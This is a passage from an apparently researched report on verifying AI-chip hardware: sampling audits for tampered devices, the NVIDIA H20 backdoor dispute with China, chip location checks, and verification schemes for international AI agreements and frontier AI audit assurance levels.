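Suppose there are N devices, of which somebody has altered D, and the auditor picks n at random. Each altered device has a probability of n/N of landing in the sample. If it does, the test catches it with probability s. The chance of catching any given altered device is therefore s × n/N, and the chance of missing it is 1 − s × n/N. The auditor fails completely only by missing all D of them, which happens with a probability of about (1 − s × n/N)^D. If β is the chance of complete failure that the auditor will accept, then

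n = N(1 − β^(1/D)) ÷ s.

The Dth root of β is the largest acceptable chance of missing any one altered device. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of devices that the auditor must catch, and multiplying that share by N gives the number of devices. Dividing by s increases this number to make up for an imperfect test.

An IAEA technical manual (1982) gives this formula for a perfect test, with an example. A plant has 12,000 containers, each with 20 kg of uranium, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A thief who empties containers completely has to empty 75 of them to take that much. With β at 5%, the inspectors need to check 470 containers.

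The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary because it treats each altered device as if it entered the sample independently of the others. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation reduces the IAEA's sample by at most three items in any case that matters to the agency.

For 10,000 devices and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives these approximate sample sizes:

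| Altered devices | Perfect test | s = 0.925 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 295 | 319 | 590 |
| 10 | 2,590 | 2,800 | 5,180 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Out of reach: testing every device gives 92.5% | Out of reach: testing every device gives 50% |

The value 0.925 is the share of planted changes that the blue team found in the 2023 imaging study, and 0.5 is the share of exchanged cells it found on the 28 nm chip. At that study's speed, one microscope would need about 56 years to image a single AI processor, so even the smallest sample in the table would take about 16,500 years of microscope time. An auditor would have to image only a small part of each chip or use a quicker test.

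The sample size depends mainly on the proportion of altered devices. If somebody altered 1% of a million devices, 300 tests would still be enough. If they altered only 100, the auditor would need about 29,500 tests.

Dividing by s assumes that the test fails by accident and independently for each device, as when dust covers part of one chip. But an attacker would probably make the same change to every altered device, and a method that cannot detect the change in one will miss it in all of them. If the method cannot detect 7.5% of the changes an attacker might make, and the attacker picks one at random, testing all 10,000 devices will reveal the tampering only 92.5% of the time, however many devices were altered.

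Real attackers don't have to choose their changes at random. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that attackers can rehearse in secret on a copy of the verification system and use only the attacks that work reliably. For a chip, that could mean buying the same model, imaging it, and choosing lookalike cells that the method mistakes for one another. A value of s from a laboratory trial with random changes is therefore probably too high.

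### What 300 clean devices show

After a clean result, the auditor can use the sample size to put an upper limit on the fault rate. If a fraction p of all devices is faulty and the test is perfect, the chance that n random devices all pass is about (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So if n random devices show no faults, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 devices, the limit is about 1%, which matches the first row of the table. If the test catches only 92.5% of faults, the limit rises to about 1.1%.

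The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If 1% or more of the devices were faulty, a sample of 300 would come out clean at most about 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the vendor is honest, which also depends on how likely tampering was before the audit.

A rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 altered devices among 10,000. At 1%, a customer who rents eight GPUs picked at random has a 7.7% chance of getting at least one altered device. Whether an attacker can do much with so few depends on the attack. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains that random inspection constrains an attacker who has to modify many devices, but does little against one who needs a single modified device to get inside a protected group of AI chips and read the data there. Stealing a signing key also takes only one device.

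Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a thief needs a fixed quantity of material, so taking less from each container means tampering with more containers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a comparable case, in which an inspector checks AI chips for evidence of a forbidden training run. Training a large model occupies many chips, and under Shavit's proposal each would keep a record of its work, so the inspector would need to find only one chip with evidence of the run. A run as large as the one for Google's PaLM language model would need 82 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for a year. If a company owned 1,000 such chips, 29 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, and if it owned 100,000, the same chance would require about 2,980 inspections a year.

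A hardware Trojan that spies on customers has no such minimum, so the auditor has to choose D by deciding how many altered devices would do unacceptable harm. Readers can learn very little from the sample size in an audit report unless the report also gives D.

### Dividing the devices into groups

The population sampled matters as much as the choice of D. Suppose an attacker sends ten altered devices to one customer, who owns 1,000 of the million devices sold. A random sample of 259 from that customer's own devices has a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. A random sample of 259 from all million devices has a chance of about 0.3%. A customer who fears being singled out therefore learns almost nothing from a clean sample of the vendor's worldwide output.

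The IAEA sorts material into groups of similar items, called strata, and samples each one. The 1982 manual shows that a thief does not gain by taking a little from every group to stay below the level that each sample can detect. If 40% of the total comes from one group, the chance of escaping notice there is about β^0.4. The thief has to escape notice in every group, so the chances multiply. The exponents add up to 1, which makes the overall chance about β however the theft is divided. In the manual's example with seven groups, three ways of splitting 1,500 kg give the thief an overall chance of escape between 4.3% and 4.9%.

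The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the thief chooses what to falsify and the inspector chooses the sample sizes. The inspector's best strategy uses almost the same sample sizes, differing by at most nine items in any group. An auditor of processors could group them by factory, production batch and customer and test the same share of each group. Apart from rounding, this would take no more tests than one sample drawn from all the processors, and it would prevent an unlucky draw from missing a whole batch.

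Inspectors also combine cheap tests on many items with expensive tests on a few. Nuclear Engineering International describes a first level of checks that looks for missing items. The next level uses weighing and radiation measurements, often accurate to 1–10%, to find partly emptied items. Laboratories analyse samples of the material, with an uncertainty of 0.1–1%, to find very small losses. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) calculate the chance of selecting a defective item separately from the chance of recognising it, which corresponds to s. They then assume that the thief knows the inspection plan and chooses the combination of thefts that is hardest to detect, which could range from emptying a few containers to taking a little from many.

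For chips, an auditor might check the serial number and attestation report of every device, photograph several hundred in infrared light, and examine a handful under an electron microscope. Only the electron microscope would have a good chance of revealing swapped cells, so the effective sample for that attack would be the handful, however many devices the audit covered in total.

### Who picks the devices and who keeps them

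The formula holds only if every device has the same chance of selection. When the vendor supplies the sample, as vendors do for certification laboratories, 300 clean devices are evidence only about those 300, because the vendor could have chosen devices it knew were clean. Huawei had a milder version of this advantage, because it knew which products the British centre wanted before it delivered them.

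The auditor first needs a complete list of the devices, because a device missing from the list cannot be sampled. The owner should finalize the list before sampling begins. Harack and colleagues describe a suitable tool, the cryptographic commitment, in which the owner hands over a fingerprint of some data and reveals the data later. The auditor can then use the fingerprint to confirm that the list has not changed. Finding devices that the owner left off the list takes other evidence, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

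In the IAEA's manual, the inspector draws the sample with a table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. This is enough if the other side trusts the inspector. A vendor or rival state might suspect the inspector of pretending to draw at random while picking machines that hold valuable secrets. To address this suspicion, the two sides can draw the sample together. Each secretly chooses a long random number and gives the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. They then reveal the numbers, check them against the fingerprints, add them, and feed the total into a public program that picks the devices. Neither side can steer the result if it can change nothing else after fixing its own number and the other side's number is random. The rules also have to treat a refusal to reveal a number as a failed audit, because otherwise a side that disliked the result could withdraw to avoid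 it.

After the draw, the auditor must check that the device reaching the laboratory is the one selected. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors could work at the data centre or have the server taken to a neutral site after the owner had removed its storage. They would compare the chip's serial number with the one they requested, which would also reveal whether the owner had secretly sold the chip. But a serial number that the chip reports electronically comes from the device under suspicion. Harack and colleagues mention a simpler identifier, a patch of glitter in adhesive that inspectors photograph and later check against the photograph. To be useful here, the patch must be on the device before anyone knows which devices the draw will select.

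The chain of custody also protects the vendor. If the auditor leaves a sealed device unwatched in the laboratory overnight, the vendor can reasonably argue that somebody altered it there.

### Limits that more samples do not remove

The result of a destructive test must also hold for the chips still in service, but Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, or to image all the transistors in one without destroying it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also raises the concern that stripping and scanning a random sample of modern chips, which can have up to 100 layers, would be too slow to detect a hardware Trojan in time.

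A chip can be used again after a lighter inspection. Shavit argues that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that the owner could hardly hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Such inspections would help detect an owner's tampering after delivery, but not a Trojan inserted at the factory, which leaves no damage. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 are another exception, because the attacker places a removable device beside the memory and leaves the processor intact.

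A finding about a chip's circuits applies for the life of the chip, but a finding about its firmware applies only until the next update. Shavit describes how an owner could exploit this by running forbidden firmware and installing the approved version shortly before an inspection. The proposed remedy is to have chips attest at an earlier date that they have the approved version. That would catch an owner who merely delayed the update, but not one who had broken attestation, which the audit may be intended to detect.

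A flaw in the shared design is in every unit, so D equals N. One device is enough to find the flaw if the test can detect it, but otherwise s is zero and no sample is large enough. For example, a laboratory could have repeated its tests on a million chips with the ROCA fault and passed them all. Sampling can help show that chips match their design, but not that the design is sound.

### Modest odds as a deterrent

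If ten of 10,000 devices have been altered, an auditor who examines 295 with a test that never misses an alteration has a 26% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one device has been altered, the chance is 3%. These odds are too low for a customer who wants proof that its machines are safe, but they may be high enough to discourage a company from cheating.

Aumann and Lindell formalized this idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), which studies parties who want to compute something together without revealing their private data. Earlier work had assumed that dishonest parties would either follow the rules while trying to learn extra information or do anything at all. Protection against the second kind was very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell proposed a covert adversary, who will cheat but does not want to be caught, and argued that this describes many companies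 and governments well. Their definition guarantees that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, the deterrence factor. The attempt may still succeed and reveal the others' private data.

The basic cut-and-choose method in cryptography resembles the sampling of chips. One party prepares two scrambled copies of a program, the other opens one at random to check it, and they use the unopened copy. If the first party has tampered with one copy, the check has a 50% chance of exposing it. With ten copies, of which the checker opens nine, the chance rises to 90%. The sampling formula gives the same result for examining nine of ten devices when one has been altered. Opening nine copies of a program takes little computation, but a buyer who destroyed nine processors for each one kept would pay ten times the price. That might be tolerable for a small, cheap security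 chip but hardly for a GPU.

Cankaya applies the covert model to AI hardware and states that audits deter cheating only if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At a 26% chance of detection, that loss must be about four times the expected gain. For a single altered device, it must be about 34 times the gain. Repeated audits raise the chance of detection as long as the altered devices stay in service. If the auditor tests 295 new devices every year, the chance of finding at least one of the ten altered devices reaches about 80% after five years.

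Nuclear safeguards rely on the same reasoning. Their stated objectives include deterring diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection". Bevill and colleagues use invented but realistic figures to describe an enrichment plant where inspectors make 137 measurements on 1,800 cylinders. A thief who chose the best mixture of cylinders would face only an 11.2% chance of detection.

The argument has two weaknesses when applied to chips. In Aumann and Lindell's definition, ε is a minimum chance of detection that the cheat cannot lower, but a cheat who alters fewer devices is less likely to be caught by sampling. The argument also assumes that whoever decides to cheat will suffer the consequences. A large chip maker has much to lose from a proven backdoor, so a modest chance of detection may well deter it. A foundry employee who expects to stay anonymous has much less to lose, and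 so does a government that secretly orders a company to alter a few devices and leaves it to take the blame. An attacker who needs the devices to work only once, for example at the start of a war, may not care about discovery afterwards.

### False alarms and denials

Under the IAEA's sampling plan, a single defective item counts as a detection, which keeps samples small but requires a test with very few false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of sound devices, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 295 sound devices, so an honest vendor would nearly always fail. To keep the chance of a false accusation below 5%, the test could wrongly flag no more than one sound device in about 5,750. Imaging is far from this standard, since it produced false alarms on all four chips in the 2023 study.

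IAEA inspectors identify a defect when a measurement differs from the declared value by more than three standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, an accurately declared container will appear overstated by that much about once in 740 measurements. Over the 137 measurements in Bevill and colleagues' example, an honest plant would have about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers had to define four quantities: the significant quantity of material, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. A plan for sampling chips also needs a figure for each of these, with the number of altered devices in place of the quantity of material.

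The manual leaves the response to a detection as a separate decision. Inspectors could check every item in the group, though this is usually impossible, or let the plant correct its records before another inspection. They would most likely estimate how much the discrepancy affects the plant's accounts. A chip auditor could similarly open more devices from the same batch or have a second laboratory examine the flagged region.

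A real defect can still have an innocent explanation. Cankaya notes that inspectors cannot tell from a technical mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the evaluation software. The risk of detection deters cheats less if they expect to pass off their work as a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya therefore recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a verdict of error or malice.

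If an auditor finds an exchanged cell, the vendor could say that its engineers corrected the design late and sent the auditor an old layout file. The auditor can make this excuse less believable by having the vendor commit to one layout for each batch before the sample is drawn. If most chips in the batch match that layout and one does not, a late correction would not plausibly explain the difference. The vendor could still blame the foundry, perhaps truthfully, and the images would not show who was responsible.

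Aumann and Lindell avoid false accusations by requiring that the protocol identify a party as a cheat only if it cheated. No physical test can guarantee this. Even with this cryptographic guarantee, the honest party originally had no way to prove the cheating to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) calls this a drawback that rules out many practical uses, and builds on a 2012 scheme that produces a proof of cheating that any third party can check.

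The nearest equivalent for hardware is a signed custody record, images that both sides fingerprint as the microscope takes them, and a second specimen for another laboratory. But if the attacker altered only one device, the test destroys the only specimen, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe the images. If there is a 50% chance that they will, the chance of exposure falls from 3% to about 1.5%, and the cheat's loss from exposure has to be about 68 times the gain to deter cheating.

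## Audits between rival states: the case of AI chips

A government whose companies buy AI chips from a rival country has to consider whether that country's government ordered the vendor to add a hidden function. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked the company for an explanation and "relevant proof materials".

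NVIDIA denied the allegation. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in remote control would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The statement lists "independent validation" among the requirements of good security but cites no audit of the H20 or any other chip.

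By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using NVIDIA's H20 chip, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell China the more powerful H200. These chips must pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the American government can collect 25% of their value. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says this detour reportedly made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities.

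The first H200s reached China in August 2026 under case-by-case import licences (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, sales were still small and Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*. China's regulator does not appear to have published any technical finding. Beijing's reluctance is weak evidence of a backdoor, because China also wants its companies to use Chinese chips.

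### What evidence could have settled the dispute

The regulator could have proved its case with a single H20 that shut down on a hidden command. NVIDIA's denial was much harder to prove because it covered everything the chip might do.

NVIDIA could have supplied its firmware's source code and build tools so that Chinese reviewers could test for binary equivalence, as Britain's Huawei centre eventually did. A successful test would have given good evidence about whether that version of the firmware contained a kill switch, but no evidence about the next update.

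To let reviewers check the circuits, NVIDIA could have supplied the design code and layout, and the reviewers could have opened H20s from Chinese companies' own stock. Imaging a whole AI processor would have taken far too long, so they would have had to image only a few blocks. Even a perfect match with the layout would not have ruled out a function that NVIDIA's designers had included. Harack and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to resist such disclosure because it could reveal trade secrets that matter to commerce and military security.

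Evidence from other countries would not have helped much. The heise online article *"Sophisticated" backdoors* describes the H20 as a chip designed specifically for China, so a clean result for the H100, from which it was derived, would not have shown that the two were alike. The H200 is also sold elsewhere, but those bound for China pass through the United States first, so a convincing sample would have to come from chips that had already arrived in China.

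Chinese companies could instead run the chips on a network with no outside connection. This would block remote commands but would not show whether the chips would carry them out. NVIDIA could realistically have offered a firmware review and a limited inspection of the silicon, which might have made the accusation less plausible but could not have refuted it.

### Location checks on exported chips

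The Chinese suspicion arose partly from proposals in the US Congress. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips into China. It would require chipmakers to know where their advanced AI processors are and to report to the government any that seem to have reached banned users. In December 2026 it was still a bill, but several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual military funding bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

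NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method that combines attestation with timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of it and cannot be in mainland China. A slower reply proves little, because the network may have been busy.

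Estimating a chip's location from the delay in its communication with servers assumes that the chip is genuine, meaning that its signing key exists nowhere else, and that the servers report accurately and are where they are supposed to be. NVIDIA controls much of this evidence. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional program that uses the attestation features of NVIDIA's chips and the delay in reaching NVIDIA's own servers.

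On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for failing to comply.

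In 2025, NVIDIA distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder. The new requirement weakens that argument, because Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for the affected companies. It is still not a backdoor, because customers know about it, and an auditor could examine the program and the data it sends. But a buyer who fears the American government now has a documented case of NVIDIA collecting information for that government, and auditing the program would not show what else the chip can do.

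### Security hardware that both sides inspect

If rival states agreed to limit AI, each would want proof that the other's data centres followed the rules, but neither would want to reveal its models or its users' data. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose pairing each AI chip with a guarantee processor, a security chip that reports on the AI chip's work and can enforce agreed limits. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the guarantee processor.

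Their first condition is a design that all sides trust. They expect existing commercial designs to fall short, because vendors face pressure to release products quickly and usually plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state. States could adapt open-source projects such as Caliptra, or develop a new design together and justify each choice to one another. The justifications are meant to expose deliberate weaknesses like those some people suspect the US National Security Agency put into two American encryption standards.

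States that cannot cooperate this closely could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock down if the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra cost would be tolerable if it raised the security hardware's overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, or put one side's enclosure inside the other's.

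The second condition is joint oversight of production. Representatives of each bloc would watch the factory, and a party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would test about one finished device in 1,000 more thoroughly and image some of those. Customers would receive devices at random, so that nobody could direct an altered batch to a chosen buyer. At this sampling rate, the chance of including at least one altered device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them, but only 1% if there are ten. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, so the factory controls matter far more than the sample for that threat.

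After delivery, states would need a register of chips and random inspections for tampering. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of the whole system could grow fairly quickly, with a temporary standard based on existing technology. Harack and colleagues warn that any new mechanism built into AI chips would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Separate security hardware could shorten that wait by working with chips already in use.

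Cankaya's most serious objection is that rival states should not expect to agree that any complex chip is trustworthy. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Aarne and Petrie rely on several layers of checks to make tampering during production harder than attacking the system elsewhere. This reasonably addresses the risk of a corrupt factory, but a flaw in the shared design that every reviewer had missed would pass every check.

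NVIDIA's objection to kill switches also applies, since some versions of the proposal would let an authority disable chips by refusing to renew their licences. States could avoid the objection by using the hardware only to verify compliance and by punishing violations in other ways.

### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose moving most of the checking away from the AI chips. Equipment in a state's data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, which act as fingerprints of the data it handled, and send them to the other state. Later, the first state would take the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and secure. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints and test whether the work had followed the rules, and only the result would leave the neutral centre.

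The TEEs already in recent AI chips can produce the commitments. This could allow a quick start but would leave both states trusting NVIDIA or another vendor. The alternative is to put narrow-purpose devices in the network to record the traffic. These devices can use older, simpler chips that laboratories can image more reliably, or that the two states can manufacture together. Harack and colleagues estimate that such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, and that the whole system could be ready within a few years of serious effort. They give no overall price and describe the cost of large-scale deployment as an open question.

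Inspectors would first have to check all the hardware in a monitored data centre, including every connection to the outside. After that, they could rely on cameras and other sensors, and return for repairs, random checks or disputes. American and Soviet inspectors worked under comparably detailed rules for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, at arguably more sensitive sites. If automated tests could not settle a question, a human assessor might examine the data and report a single yes-or-no answer. In an extreme case, the assessor might have to live in isolation for years to protect what they had learned.

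The neutral data centre's own processors are the weak point. The proposal uses TEEs there to hide each side's data and tests from the other, even when network devices make the commitments. The centre needs fast, advanced chips to run large models, so NCC Group's argument about the chip builder's power also applies to those chips.

Harack and colleagues suggest disconnecting the centre from outside networks, which would make it much harder for a hidden function to send data to its maker. They also suggest running both ways of making commitments in parallel, so that if one fails, the other may still work. Neither measure proves that the processors are free of hidden functions, but both reduce the harm such functions could do. The host country could still seize the building if the agreement collapsed, so choosing its location would be a political problem as well as a technical one.

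### Treating foreign chips as untrusted

Cankaya assumes that a state should never trust a chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it. The proposed system therefore does not rely on honest attestation reports from the AI chips. Network taps, simple devices with fixed circuits, would fingerprint the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting state.

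The state that owns the data centre would distrust taps built by its rival. An optical splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, would therefore give the owner a copy of everything a tap sends out. The owner could calculate the same fingerprints from its own record of the traffic and confirm that the tap had sent nothing else. Both sides can inspect a splitter under a microscope because it contains no computing parts.

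The inspecting state would later choose some fingerprints at random and ask for the underlying data to be checked. The check would take place in a sealed room inside the owner's data centre, using at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each cluster would repeat the original computation and test whether it followed the rules. Nothing could leave the room unless all the clusters agreed.

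A cluster could use fast foreign chips for the heavy computation and a small domestic device to control them. The device would give the fast chips the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer, then compare the two answers itself. AI chips can round numbers differently, so an exact comparison requires records of the hardware model, software versions, number of requests processed together and other details. Cankaya argues that a different processor can use these records to reproduce the result exactly.

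Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Some of the parts do not exist yet. For example, nobody has built a fixed-circuit version of the device that would remove hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya also lists installing and powering the equipment securely as unsolved problems.

The system requires trust in buildings instead of chips, which is probably its greatest weakness. Cameras, sensors or guards would have to ensure that no connection bypassed the taps. The sealed rooms would need even stricter protection, because they would hold model weights and customers' data alongside computers built by a rival, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Each additional room would add another place where protection might fail. Cankaya argues that a room might need only three racks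 of equipment, which is much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, might eventually replace these rooms. In one published test, a single NVIDIA A100 GPU took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter language model had processed one text correctly. Cankaya calculates that at that speed, 100 GPUs could check enough random requests each day to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of a 200,000-GPU fleet's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same result. Existing proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of ordinary AI chips.

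### What auditors would still have to check

| Claim | Guarantee processors (Aarne and Petrie) | Neutral data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Taps and repeated computation (Cankaya) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuineness | The keys in every guarantee processor | The keys in the recording devices and the neutral centre's chips | Who made each device; each state protects its own keys |
| Coverage | Whether the processor observes all relevant work | Whether any connection goes unrecorded | Whether any connection goes unrecorded |
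| Correspondence | The processor's firmware | The recording devices' firmware and the test programs | No joint audit of the checking devices; each state verifies its own |
| Enforcement | The processor and its enclosure | The secrecy of both sides' data in the neutral centre | The sealed rooms and one-way connections |
| Absence of hidden functions | The processor and its enclosure | The recording devices and the neutral centre's chips | The optical parts; each state answers for its own chips |
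| Uniformity | All the security hardware produced | All the recording devices and the neutral centre's chips | The optical parts, by random inspection |

Using computers from more makers makes results more trustworthy but puts secrets at greater risk. Suppose each of three computers, all from different makers, independently has a 10% chance of containing a hidden function that falsifies results. Suppose also that a false result can pass only when all three agree on it. All three would then have to be compromised, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if each independently has a 10% chance of leaking secrets, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This is why Cankaya's proposal requires sealing the room as well as comparing the answers.

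The makers must also be independent. Harack and colleagues point out that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines needed to make them. If the three makers shared a factory with a 2% chance of compromising all their chips, the overall risk would be at least 2%, however different their designs were. Cankaya reduces this problem by requiring separate supply chains and using simple devices for the critical comparisons, since these can be made without the most advanced factories.

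Repeating a computation detects false results but cannot keep a chip running, so it would not have reassured a Chinese company that feared a kill switch in its H20s. Buying some chips from other makers would limit the damage if a kill switch were used. China's promotion of its own chips offers the same protection, although China also has commercial motives for it.

Many countries have no chip industry of their own. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a country could trust a device containing a processor from each of two rival blocs, as long as it believed the blocs would not collude.

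## How to write down the trust that remains

An audit of attested hardware usually ends with a list of findings, and the relying party has to work out which of the six claims still lack evidence. Accountants, safety engineers and AI governance researchers have developed ways to state those gaps directly.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants who check something other than financial accounts, such as a company's compliance with a law, can follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that a statement is accurate in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and says only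 whether anything came to light that suggests the statement is materially wrong. The standard still applies to most subjects, but IAASB (2025) replaces it for sustainability reports from December 2026.

Limited assurance can mean anything from slightly more than a trivial check to just short of reasonable assurance, so the accountant must also summarise the work. It is a type of job that the accountant and client agree on at the start, whereas the Huawei board's "only limited assurance" was an unfavourable verdict on the products.

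Two of the standard's rules would improve hardware audits. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence on a matter that could be material must give a conclusion that holds "except for" that matter, decline to give a conclusion, or withdraw. Under this rule, Google's first TDX team would probably have had to add an exception for MCHECK to its favourable verdict. The standard also allows separate conclusions of different strengths on different aspects of a subject, so a hardware auditor could offer reasonable assurance on correspondence, limited assurance on enforcement and none on hidden functions.

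The standard is less suitable for products that change often, because an accountant has no duty to check anything after the date of the report. A firmware update the next day could make a hardware audit obsolete.

### Assumptions, exclusions and assurance cases

Security researchers usually list their assumptions. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues designed TrustMee so that the device being checked also specifies the program that interprets its attestation report. The verifier runs this program in isolation, so a bug in it should not compromise the verifier. The researchers still have to assume that an approved program interprets the report correctly, so a relying party trusts the checking software as well as the chip. TrustMee includes the program's fingerprint in its result so that the relying party can identify the software it is trusting.

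A list of exclusions is more useful if it gives reasons. Swidowski and colleagues left out MigTD, Intel's helper program for migration, because it was not ready, and MCHECK because they could not get its source code. They knew the risk of leaks through memory-access patterns but chose to exclude them. A customer could look for a later review of MigTD, press Intel to open MCHECK's source code, and commission separate tests for the leaks.

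Unlike a list of assumptions, an assurance case shows which conclusions depend on each one. The writer of an assurance case breaks a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence or a stated assumption to each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases, a common kind of assurance case, as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

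For example, a customer might claim that the host cannot use debug mode to read a TDX virtual machine's memory. This depends on two smaller claims:

- Debug mode was off when the hardware signed the attestation report. The evidence is the report itself.
- Nobody can turn debug mode on later. The evidence is Intel's design, which makes that setting permanent.

In 2025, Google found a migration flaw that disproved the claim that nobody could turn debug mode on later. If this argument had been written down, a customer could have seen immediately that the main claim had failed for machines that permit migration. A reviewer might also have noticed, before the flaw was found, that part of the argument relied on a design document, and asked for a test.

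An assurance case can only include risks that its writer has thought of. If WhatsApp's developers had written one before their audit, it would probably have omitted the unmeasured settings disk. The vendor usually writes the case, so someone else has to look for missing claims as well as check the evidence.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable AI models. For each level, they describe what auditors take for granted or cannot detect. They consider their cost estimates very uncertain.

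| Level | Typical work | What a reader must still assume | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mainly on one system | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with internal documents and staff interviews | The areas sampled are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | $1 million or more |
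| AAL-3, high | Several years, with access to all models and decisions | Monitoring works, at least one auditor is honest and competent, and nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including hardware attestation and destructive tests of hardware samples | Nobody has a completely new method of evasion or an unknown attack on well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

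"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The paper, published in January 2026, describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time but says it might be ready in late 2027 if investment began soon.

A reader who knows an audit's level therefore knows roughly which assumptions it depends on. But the assumptions listed for AAL-4 seem too few. An AAL-4 audit uses attestation as evidence, so it depends on all six claims about the hardware, and destructive tests would only weakly support some of them.

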